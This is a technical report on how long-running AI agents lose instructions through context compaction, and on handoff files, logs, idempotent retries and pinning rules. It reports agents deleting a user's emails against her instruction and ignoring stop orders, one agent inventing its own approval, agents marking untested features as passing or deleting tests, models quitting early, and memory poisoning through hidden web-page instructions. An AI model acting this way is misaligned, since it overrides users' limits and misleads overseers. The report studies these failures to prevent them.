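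Other work supports the idea behind it. Strands used the method from *PRO-LONG*, which matched or beat the best earlier results on the public games using between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens, with a limit of 500 moves. Anthropic's hosted agent service also stores a complete log outside the context, so the harness can fetch earlier events after a summary has replaced them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that it is hard to predict which tokens later steps will need.

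### Compaction in longer jobs

The games on ARC-AGI-3 test how well an agent learns, but few operators run agents that play puzzles. Salle and colleagues studied jobs closer to ordinary technical work. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, on three benchmarks:

- **PaperBench** asks the agent to write code that reproduces a machine-learning paper. The researchers used 3 of its 20 papers.
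- **ProgramBench** asks it to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. They used two file managers, broot and nnn.
- **PostTrainBench** gives it ten hours and one H100 chip to improve a small language model. They used two models and three target tests.

The first experiment varied the context length at which the harness compacted the history into a summary, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the harness compacted GPT-5.4's history about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex's about 28 times, compared with two or fewer times at the highest. Task scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini rarely filled its context enough to trigger compaction, so its results are not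 very informative.

The researchers then compared five strategies at 160,000 tokens. In the baseline, the model summarises its own work. The other four each change one thing. The table shows the PaperBench scores:

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the same model | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also clear old tool results | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
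| Also save the full history to a file | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | 0.24 |
| Remove older reasoning before summarising | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Within the margin of error | 0.43 | 0.18 |

None of the alternatives clearly beat the baseline on any benchmark. The saved history made every detail recoverable but didn't help. An agent won't search an old file unless it suspects that something is missing. In the Strands harness, by contrast, each new agent can't play without consulting the log.

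Each PaperBench score comes from only about six successful runs, two for each paper, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. PostTrainBench results varied too much to support any conclusion about the threshold. For the models with million-token windows, the thresholds were only 16 to 38 percent of the window, so the study doesn't show what happens when a harness waits until the window is almost full. The models are several releases old.

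The large drops are harder to dismiss, and they differ by model. Removing reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 16 points but didn't lower the other two models' scores. A cheap summariser worked for Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because Anthropic made both models, but did badly for OpenAI's. An operator who switches models therefore needs to retest the compaction method.

Salle and colleagues think these benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is. In the benchmarks, the goal never changes and no user interrupts. The agent's progress is saved in its files, so after a compaction it can read its code and carry on. But a rule about how to do the work often exists only in the conversation, so compaction can lose it.

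### How rules disappear from summaries

ProgramBench has three such rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear once, in the opening message. The summarising prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist, yet summaries omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth, and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

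Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary still contained each rule. One researcher checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. When they disagreed, the model had usually marked a rule as present that the researcher considered missing, so the summaries may have lost slightly more rules than the model's verdicts indicate.

It is tempting to treat each compaction as a fresh, equal risk to every rule that remains. The first compaction puts that risk at $p = 0.92/3$, or about 31 percent. After $k$ compactions, the expected number of missing rules would be

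$$3 \times \left[1 - (1-p)^k\right]$$

| Compaction | Missing rules, measured | Missing rules, if losses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

If losses were independent from one compaction to the next, only about one rule in 39 would survive ten compactions. In the study, more than one in three survived, so the assumption of independence is wrong.

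One reason is that the average combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary on average and never all three, while GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some rules may also be more likely to survive than others. Once a summary lists a rule under a heading for instructions, the model may copy that list into the next summary. If one of the three rules were never lost and each of the others had a 46 percent chance of disappearing at every compaction, the average number missing would be 0.92 after the first compaction and 2.00 after the tenth, close to the measured values.

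However, that version predicts no loss beyond two rules, and the measured average keeps rising. Part of the rise probably occurs because the averages for late compactions come mostly from models that lose more rules. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run, far less often than the GPT models, and the average at the thirtieth compaction is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall average. The combined curve can't predict how quickly a particular agent will lose its rules. An operator can find that out by checking that agent's saved summaries after the first, fifth and tenth compactions.

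The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. An AI judge found that the next summary kept 81 percent of 269 user constraints, and a second judge put the figure at about 75 percent. Summaries left out 6 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of limits on what the agent could change, such as the limit on changing the invoice database in the payment example.

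The study shows that summaries lose rules, but not that these losses cause agents to break them. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6 percent of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3 percent where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, counting only constraints that became relevant again, the rates were 29 percent for dropped rules and 19 percent for kept ones. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, when the full text was still in the context.

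### Context anxiety and the case for resets

Summaries can also fail if the model behaves differently near its context limit. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low, so it often stopped with plenty of room left. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", a term that implies nothing about feelings.

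Cognition found that instructions telling Sonnet 4.5 to keep working helped only if they appeared at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition also turned on the model's million-token window but never used more than 200,000 tokens of it, and the model then behaved as if it had ample room. Sonnet 4.5 wrote many notes for itself, but they left out details of the task, and Cognition's agent, Devin, performed worse when it relied on them instead of Cognition's own summaries.

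Anthropic tried both compaction and resets with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction continued the same session, and the model still tended to finish early. A reset gave the model an almost empty context window, which removed the pressure to wrap up, and Anthropic's engineer considered resets essential for long jobs with this model. Resets also made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delay to every run.

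Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing the behaviour, so Anthropic removed the resets and ran each job as one continuous session with automatic compaction. It later described the resets as "dead weight". With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the agent that wrote the code worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic did not report success rates with and without resets, so the evidence is one team's experience with its own harness.

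In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured a broader form of context anxiety. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and counted how often a model gave up, claiming the solution would be too long, although all the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. Such claims accounted for 73.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 10.7 percent of Sonnet 4.5's. The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 is compatible with Cognition's account, because the puzzles didn't put the model near the end of a long working session.

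When the model expressed this worry, it overestimated its token use by about 24 percent, while in other answers it underestimated it by 19 percent. The researchers asked for the estimates only after the model had finished, so a bad estimate may not have made it give up. Further training on successful solutions without such claims cut the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that developers can train it away.

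An operator who inherits a harness with resets can check whether they still help by running the same jobs with resets and with compaction alone. If the agent finishes as much work without resets, they only add overhead. Resets between unrelated tasks may still be worth keeping, since the old conversation is of little use in the next task.

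## Storing work so that the next session can resume it

Even when the model no longer needs resets, a session can end because the harness crashes, the operator stops the job overnight, or the work outgrows the context window. The next session then depends on what the last one stored outside its context. slhck.info (2026), a developer's blog, reports that Claude Code and Codex now run far longer than the developer would have expected a year earlier, but that a whole project is still too much for one session.

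### A feature list, a progress file and a version history

The best-known method comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a good web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Early in the project, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. It left no notes, so in the next session the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to run again. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session would see that many features worked and declare the project finished.

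Anthropic's solution is to use the first session to prepare for the others. That session creates:

- a script that starts the application
- a list of every feature the product needs, each with steps for testing it and a mark that says it is failing
- a progress file, in which each session records what it did
- a repository in Git, a program that saves versions of the files with a short message about each and can restore earlier ones

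The list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 entries. One reads "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", followed by five test steps and the mark `"passes": false`.

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. Check which folder it is in, then read the progress file, the feature list and the recent Git messages.
2. Start the application and test its basic functions, such as sending a message and getting a reply.
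3. Choose the most important feature that still fails.
4. Build it and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Mark it as passing, save the code in Git and update the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time keeps the agent from attempting the whole application at once. The agent can't reasonably declare success while the list still contains failing entries. The test in step 2 catches undocumented faults from the last session before the agent builds on them. Git lets the agent return to a version that worked.

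The method relies on agents marking features accurately, but Anthropic found that they often marked features as complete without testing them properly. They ran small tests of the code but didn't notice when a feature didn't work for a user. Giving the agents a browser tool helped a great deal, although it couldn't show them the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that used those windows had more bugs.

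An agent could also delete a test it can't pass, so Anthropic told it in strong terms to change nothing in the list except the marks. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic engineers (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), describes a stronger safeguard, in which a separate agent tests the work. When one agent working alone built a tool for making video games, the result looked finished, but the arrow keys did nothing when a game was running. In another run, a separate tester tried to play the game and reported specific faults to the builder. That run took about six hours and cost about $200.

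Anthropic did not report success rates with and without the method, and tested it only on web applications. The method is also slow. According to the instructions for *autonomous coding*, a software package built on it, each session takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so 200 features at one per session would take between 17 and 50 hours. Prabaker and Wilson say that later sessions had to carry out bad design decisions from the long list written on the first day, and that newer models need less detailed plans. Their simplified harness for Claude Opus 4.6 still keeps the shared records in files.

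Anthropic's current documentation, *Memory tool*, recommends the same routine for projects that span several sessions. When an operator turns on the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the agent to assume that its context might reset at any moment. This makes the agent more likely to save its progress as it works, which matters because a session that crashes never reaches its final update.

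### A complete log outside the harness

A progress file contains only what the agent chose to write down. The harness can instead record every event automatically, as Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, does.

Anthropic at first kept the session, the harness and the sandbox in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. From outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a dropped connection or a failed container. Engineers could rarely look inside because the container often held customers' data.

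Managed Agents separates the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is an append-only log that the harness writes to. The harness runs elsewhere and stores nothing that it would need after a crash. It calls the sandbox the way it calls any other tool.

Suppose an agent is copying 40 tables from a company's old customer database to a new one. It has finished table 17, `invoices`, and has just started table 18, `payments`, when the harness crashes. The end of the log might look like this:

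| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| 211 | Model requests a copy of `invoices` |
| 212 | Sandbox returns "48,210 rows copied" |
| 213 | Model requests a comparison of the two versions |
| 214 | Sandbox returns "48,210 rows in both, no differences in sample" |
| 215 | Model requests a copy of `payments` |

The service starts a new harness with `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession(id)`, rebuilds the model's context from it and continues from event 215. It doesn't have to copy `invoices` again because events 212 and 214 contain the results. The log has a request for `payments` but no result, so it doesn't show whether the database copied that table.

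If the sandbox fails instead, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error. The model can try again in a new container, which the service sets up from a standard recipe. The log may then record the agent writing a file that the new container doesn't have.

A harness that stores a complete log instead of a summary doesn't have to decide in advance which details to keep. If the agent finds strange dates in table 31 and has already solved the same problem in table 6, the harness can fetch the table 6 events, including the exact command the agent used. The log also keeps the output of every check, so a later session can catch a false claim that a check passed.

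A full log is usually too long for the context window, so something has to choose which parts to load. In the compaction tests by Salle and colleagues, saving the full history to a file did not improve results. A log also records only what passed through the harness. If a colleague deletes a table by hand overnight, the deletion won't be in the log.

Operators can start without a hosted service. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what Anthropic and Google sell is the work of making such an agent recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale.

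### Handing over the migration after table 17

Suppose the operator of the migration has no complete log, and the new session gets only a handoff. The old session might have left this:

> The migration is going well. 17 of 40 tables are done and the date problem is fixed. Payments is under way. Continue with the remaining tables, and be careful with contacts.

Every sentence may be true, but none identifies the 17 finished tables or shows whether anyone checked them. None explains the date problem either, so the new session may copy the other tables with wrong dates. The session also has no way to find out why `contacts` needs care, and the user's instructions are missing.

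A better handoff would look like this:

> **Task, in the user's words:** "Copy all 40 tables from crm_old to crm_new. Don't change anything in crm_old. Ask me before you leave out a column."
>
> **Status, 3 March, 14:31 UTC:** 17 passed, 1 started, 1 waiting for the user, 21 not started. The full list is in tables.json. "Passed" means that check_table.sh found equal row counts and no differences in 500 sampled rows.
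>
> **Started:** payments (table 18), operation ID copy-payments. No result has been recorded yet.
>
> **Waiting:** contacts (table 23). The new design has no column for fax numbers. I asked the user about this at 13:50.
>
> **Decisions:** Dates in crm_old are in Berlin time. convert_dates.py changes them to UTC. Converting them inside the database failed on rows without a date, so don't try that again.
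>
> **Next:** Find out whether payments was copied. Then copy refunds (table 19).

This takes only a few hundred tokens. The new session can run `check_table.sh` on a few finished tables before it continues, so it doesn't have to rely on the old session's record of them. The note about the failed conversion keeps the new session from repeating a mistake that isn't recorded in the database.

The agent has to update the handoff before and after each table so that a crash leaves at most one table in doubt. Prabaker and Wilson recommend two records: a log with the time of each attempt, what went wrong and whether the fix worked, and a description of the project that the agent keeps up to date. In the migration, the reason for converting dates belongs in the description because it applies to every remaining table.

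Keeping the current status separate from the log also helps the agent see it when the log is too long to display in full. According to the description of Anthropic's memory tool that Claude receives, files over 16,000 characters appear cut off when the agent opens them. If each table adds 500 characters to the log, it exceeds that length after table 32. The agent can ask for the rest, but it might not notice that the newest entries are missing.

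### Actions that may or may not have finished

The new session still has to find out whether `payments` was copied. The copy command may never have reached the database, or it may have failed partway. The database may also have finished the copy after the harness crashed, or may still be running it. If the agent resends the command without checking, the new table may contain every payment twice, and if it assumes the copy succeeded, the payments may be missing.

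An agent can crash between taking an action and writing "done", whichever it does first, so even careful notes can't guarantee that the next session will know whether the action happened. The best the agent can do is record its intention before acting and the result afterwards. If the next session finds an intention without a result, it must treat the action as one that may or may not have happened.

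A unique operation identifier makes it safe to send the command again. It works like this:

1. The agent writes the identifier `copy-payments` in the handoff.
2. It sends the copy command to the database with that identifier.
3. The database stores the identifier in a list and copies the rows in a single transaction, which means that either both changes take effect or neither does.
4. If the same identifier arrives again, the database finds it in the list and doesn't copy the rows a second time.

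Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The identifier makes the copy idempotent only if the new session reuses it. If the harness creates a random identifier for each attempt, the database treats the repeat as a new job. The database must also refuse duplicates in the list. Then, if the old copy is still running, the second attempt has to wait until the old one finishes or fails.

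In the new session, the agent should first look for `copy-payments` in the database's list. If it is there, the agent runs `check_table.sh` and marks the table as passed if the check succeeds. If it isn't, the agent sends the command again with the same identifier.

Many payment services accept such identifiers too, but they may delete them after a while. An agent that resumes a week later should look up the charge itself. Other actions need other checks:

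| Unfinished action | How to check | If the check is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a card | Search the payment service for the order number | Ask a person before charging again |
| Send an email | Search the sent folder | Decide whether a duplicate or a missing email would do more harm |
| Create a cloud server | List the servers with the job's label | Don't create another until someone has looked at the bill |
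| Set a customer's status to "active" | Read the status | Set it again, since repeating it changes nothing |

Summaries are especially risky because, as Ding and colleagues warn, a shortened memory can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still do well on tests of general recall. They classified 435 works on persistent agents and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it. Operators should therefore test recovery themselves. They can stop the harness just after it sends a command, start a new session in a test environment, and count the missing and duplicate results.

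### Files, searchable stores and hosted memory

The migration's records fit in two or three short files. An agent that has served customers for a year may have thousands of notes, and it can't read them all at the start of each session. The main options are:

| | Files | Searchable store | Provider-hosted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent finds information | Opens files by name | A search returns the passages most similar to its question | Depends on the service, often files |
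| Who holds the data | Usually the operator | The operator or a database company | The provider |
| Best use | One project with a clear status | Many separate facts from a long history | Agents that already run on the provider's service |
| Main weakness | Files become long and disorganised | The search may miss the right passage | The operator depends on the provider for access |

The company that makes a tool doesn't always store the tool's data. Anthropic's memory tool belongs in the first column because Claude only sends requests to change the files, and the operator's own software carries them out. Operators can also keep such files when they change providers.

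A searchable store uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the agent's question $q$ and compares it with each stored passage $m$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot m}{|q|\,|m|}$$

The store then adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's context. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared this method with four others on 491 questions about conversations from three public datasets. The other methods kept only the latest messages, wrote summaries, built a graph of people and things, or added web searches. The main measure was how often the five highest-ranked memories included the message containing the answer.

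Search scored highest, with an average of 0.792 out of 1, and summaries came second with 0.556. On LoCoMo, a dataset in which the answer often lies many sessions back, search scored 0.573 and no other method scored above 0.005. Such a low score is unsurprising for the method that kept only the latest messages, since it had discarded older ones, but it is harder to explain for summaries. In Cherif's example, a summary preserves a book title from eight sessions earlier, so the low score may partly reflect how the benchmark credits summaries.

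Finding the right message also did not guarantee a good answer. Answers based on search scored only 0.156 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers. Cherif used a small 7-billion-parameter model, and a current hosted model would probably do better with the same passages. Search added about 5,100 tokens to each question, compared with about 300 for keeping the latest messages.

Answering questions about old conversations is quite different from resuming a job. Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026), in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, tested something closer to it. Their agent produced dashboards and reports from data. In an earlier session the user had specified the format, and in the test the user didn't repeat it. The researchers compared an agent without memory, one with the full earlier conversation, and one with a short record of the user's requirements,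 the structure of the data, the available tools and the rules for the output:

| What the new session received | Completed | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the earlier session | 0 of 12 | 3,800 |
| The full conversation | 8 of 12 | 7,700 |
| The short record | 12 of 12 | 3,900 |

The agent without memory could hardly have succeeded, since it never received the format. The more useful comparison is between the other two, and there the evidence is thin. They differed in four trials, all in favour of the short record. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all four would favour the same one is

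$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

The short record did at least as well here with half the tokens, but the study doesn't show that it leads to more completed tasks. In a second test, the researchers, who work at Apple, used 24 business tasks they had written themselves, in which users could restate their requirements. The agent completed 23 with the short record, 19 without memory and 17 with the full conversation. These differences could also be due to chance, and the researchers ran each task only once.

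Pedada and colleagues deliberately discard reasoning, tool records and failed attempts. That makes sense for a weekly report, which starts from scratch each time. In the half-finished migration, the same rule would remove the note about the failed date conversion and the only sign that the copy of `payments` had begun.

Neither study tested plain files or a provider's hosted memory, so this report has no good basis for ranking all three. Hosted memory offers services that an operator would otherwise have to build. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as repeated mistakes, and reorganises the memories. The operator can let it make changes automatically or review them first. Reviewing them first is safer for an agent that handles money or customer data, because one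 wrong generalisation could affect every later session.

### Memories that are out of date, false or contradictory

An agent can find a stored note easily and still be misled because the note is out of date. If the user answers the question about fax numbers by email and nobody updates the handoff, the next session will leave `contacts` untouched or ask again. Other outdated notes cause repeated errors, such as when an agent keeps trying a server's old address and starts changing network settings to fix the problem. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override new evidence because it ranks higher in a search. Every note about something that can change should therefore have a date, and the agent should check the current state before relying on the note.

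False notes are harder to spot because the work may seem to go smoothly. If the agent marked table 9 as passed without running the check, every later session will skip that table, and the final report will list all 40 tables as finished. Only a check that doesn't rely on the notes, such as running `check_table.sh` on every table at the end, will reveal the error.

False notes can also come from an attacker. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and saves them, it may trust them as its own notes in a later session. The first sign may be an action that nobody in the current session requested, long after the agent visited the page. *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's service, warns that agents can write to the service's memory stores by default. It advises operators to make a store read-only if the agent doesn't need to change it.

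Contradictory notes make an agent inconsistent. Suppose one file has an instruction to convert all dates to UTC and an older one has an instruction to keep Berlin time. The agent may convert the dates in some sessions and not in others, depending on which file it opens first. In a coding project, the Git history may show the same lines changing back and forth from session to session. Such contradictions often arise because an agent adds a correction without removing the original. The current rule should exist in only one place, and the agent should overwrite the old rule when it changes. The earlier version can stay in the log.

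Anthropic also recommends regularly deleting memory files that the agent hasn't opened for a long time. This removes clutter, but how recently a file was opened is a poor test of its accuracy. An agent may go eleven months without opening its instructions for closing the year's accounts, and they may still be correct. The rule would also never delete a false note that the agent reads every day.

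## Keeping the operator's instructions in force after a reset

A standing instruction is a rule from the operator or user that stays in force throughout a job, such as "ask before deleting". Salle and colleagues found that summaries often drop such rules, but their results don't show whether agents then break them more often.

### An inbox emptied without permission

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that her agent had deleted her email. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a Mac mini. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she had asked it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It began trashing messages in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

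Her screenshots support much of this. They show the agent's commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and her messages "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". In a later reply, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry in the AI Incident Database, describes only an attempted deletion that Yue reported, and it is based on one press article.

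Yue's own diagnosis was that compaction lost her instruction. She wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. This is plausible, but her posts don't include the compaction summary, so nobody else can check whether the instruction was missing from it.

When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That is weak evidence that the rule was in its context during the deletions, because her question had just repeated it. If she sent her orders to stop after the compaction, losing the earlier rule doesn't explain why they had no effect. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in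 the agent's files, but might have missed one.

### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked for suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to". Nothing outside the model blocked a deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

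| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated once | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37 percent). In one session the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

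The 100 sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent runs would be, because they come from only 20 runs. The researchers continued each run with five different phrases, so the five sessions from each run share a summary. The finding of zero violations before compaction also rests on those 20 runs. If the agent broke the rule in 14 percent of runs on average, 20 runs without a violation would still occur about one time in 20.

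Restating the rule more than halved the number of sessions with deletions. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### How often summaries keep a rule

For their main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules about actions, private information, working methods, preferences and the format of replies. They put each rule in the user's first message in 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, which gave 750 cases for each kind of work and each compaction method. GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened context still contained the rule. A person who judged 50 of the cases without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts reached the same verdict on all 50.

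On average, only 17 percent of the rules survived, but the results vary enormously:

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete less informative tokens (LLMLingua-2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary by Gemma-4-E4B | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
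| The same, with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the table, averages 50 percent, and the other six methods average 6 percent. Its histories were also longer, at 220,000 tokens. The chat results are weak evidence about a single coherent job, because each 100,000-token chat history joins about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as expired, even though the rule began "For the rest of this session".

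Retention on the tool-use histories reached about 90 percent when they were only 10,000 tokens long. The summaries barely grew with the input. Those by gpt-oss-120b averaged 672 tokens for the short histories and 857 for histories ten times as long, so a smaller share of a long history could fit. Compacting earlier would therefore save more rules each time, but the harness would also compact more often. The researchers did not test whether more rules would survive a whole session.

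The position of a rule mattered even more than its wording. On the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints section kept 36 percent of rules from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message. Users usually state their rules at the start, where the model was least likely to keep them. When the rule was in the first message, the model kept a plainly worded rule 24 percent of the time. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised that to 38 percent, adding "For the rest of this session" instead raised it to 36 percent, and adding both raised it to 37 percent. Repeating a rule up to about ten times also helped, with little gain after 30.

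The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them. Larger models probably do better, since most users' constraints survived the next summary in the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined.

Storing the rules separately worked much better than any change to the wording. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copied lasting rules into a list, which the harness added after the summary. This method preserved 90 percent of the rules in chat, 94 percent in tool use and 95 percent in research. Rules about actions, such as waiting for approval, were preserved least often, at 88 percent. An operator should therefore enter the most important ones by hand.

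### Keeping a rule and obeying it

Wang and colleagues also measured compliance, because an agent can ignore a rule that is in its summary or behave correctly after the rule has disappeared. In one case, a rule told the agent to show its drafts before sending anything, and the user asked it to email Sarah. The model had to choose between showing the draft and sending the email. With only two options, guessing scores 50 percent, and gpt-oss-120b scored 46 to 51 percent with no rule.

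To correct for this, the researchers calculated how much of the rule's possible benefit remained after compaction:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{rule at end}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

Each $c$ is the share of correct choices. For tool use with gpt-oss-120b summaries that have a constraints section, the result is $(60.7 - 46.1)/(98.4 - 46.1)$, or about 28 percent.

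A rule needs to be near the end of the prompt. With the full tool-use history, before any compaction, and the rule in the first message, the model chose correctly only 65 percent of the time. With the summary followed by the rule, it scored 98.4 percent. So 33 of the 38 points between the ordinary summary and the best result were already missing before the harness removed anything. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4-mini's research summaries. They contained the rule in 98.0 percent of cases, but the model that read them chose correctly in only 85.7 percent, compared with 99.0 percent when the rule came right before the question.

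By contrast, at most 28.6 percent of the GitHub constraints survived compaction, yet the model complied with 80 to 86 percent afterward, probably because it would have followed many of them without being told.

Because multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for real work, the researchers also tested six of the rules by letting the model respond freely and call tools. Excluding responses too unclear to judge, the model complied 31.8 percent of the time with the summary alone and 99.7 percent with the rule added, so the question format does not explain the gap. But most of the compliance results come from gpt-oss-120b, and the other two models that answered the questions were smaller. A current hosted model may follow a distant rule more reliably.

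### Reinserting rules after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, followed nine rules, checking their tool calls directly. For example, one rule banned emails to anyone outside the company, and a later request asked the agent to send one. No model broke any of the rules while they were fully visible to it. After one compaction, the agents broke them in 30 percent of runs. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

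Three judge models assessed 81 of the compacted contexts, and a majority found the rule in 18, or 22 percent. That is close to Wang and colleagues' 17 percent, but the match means little because retention depends heavily on the summary's length limit. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, retention fell from 88 to 23 percent. The judges also often disagreed. Even so, behaviour clearly differed, with no violations in the 18 sessions where the rule survived and a 40 percent violation rate in the other 63.

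Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Yue's instruction is like the spending limit, because deleting old newsletters is normal for an email assistant unless someone forbids it.

Whether an agent keeps following the rules also depends on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. Each pairing had only 15 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

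Where the rule was stored made an even clearer difference. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the block of instructions that the harness keeps unchanged. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user message and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file survives compaction. The text survives on disk, but the model can follow a rule stored there only if the harness loads it into the context again.

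In Chen's remedy, called pinning, the harness stores the rules outside the compacted text, reinserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are present. The pinned text took about 47 tokens. With it, agents broke no rules in 189 runs, and in a separate test, adding 15 unrelated rules to the relevant one caused no violations. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the full history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

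In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions despite the restated rule. Differences from Chen's test could explain this. Chen's agents received the rule and a forbidden request, made one tool call and stopped. The inbox agent received the restated rule once and could then read nearly 100,000 more tokens, sometimes with a summary that described its task as deleting emails. In a long session, the harness should therefore repeat the rules near the end of each request. Repeating 200 tokens of rules in all 200 calls of a job adds about $0.16 at Claude Opus 5.5's ordinary input price.

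### A procedure for preserving rules

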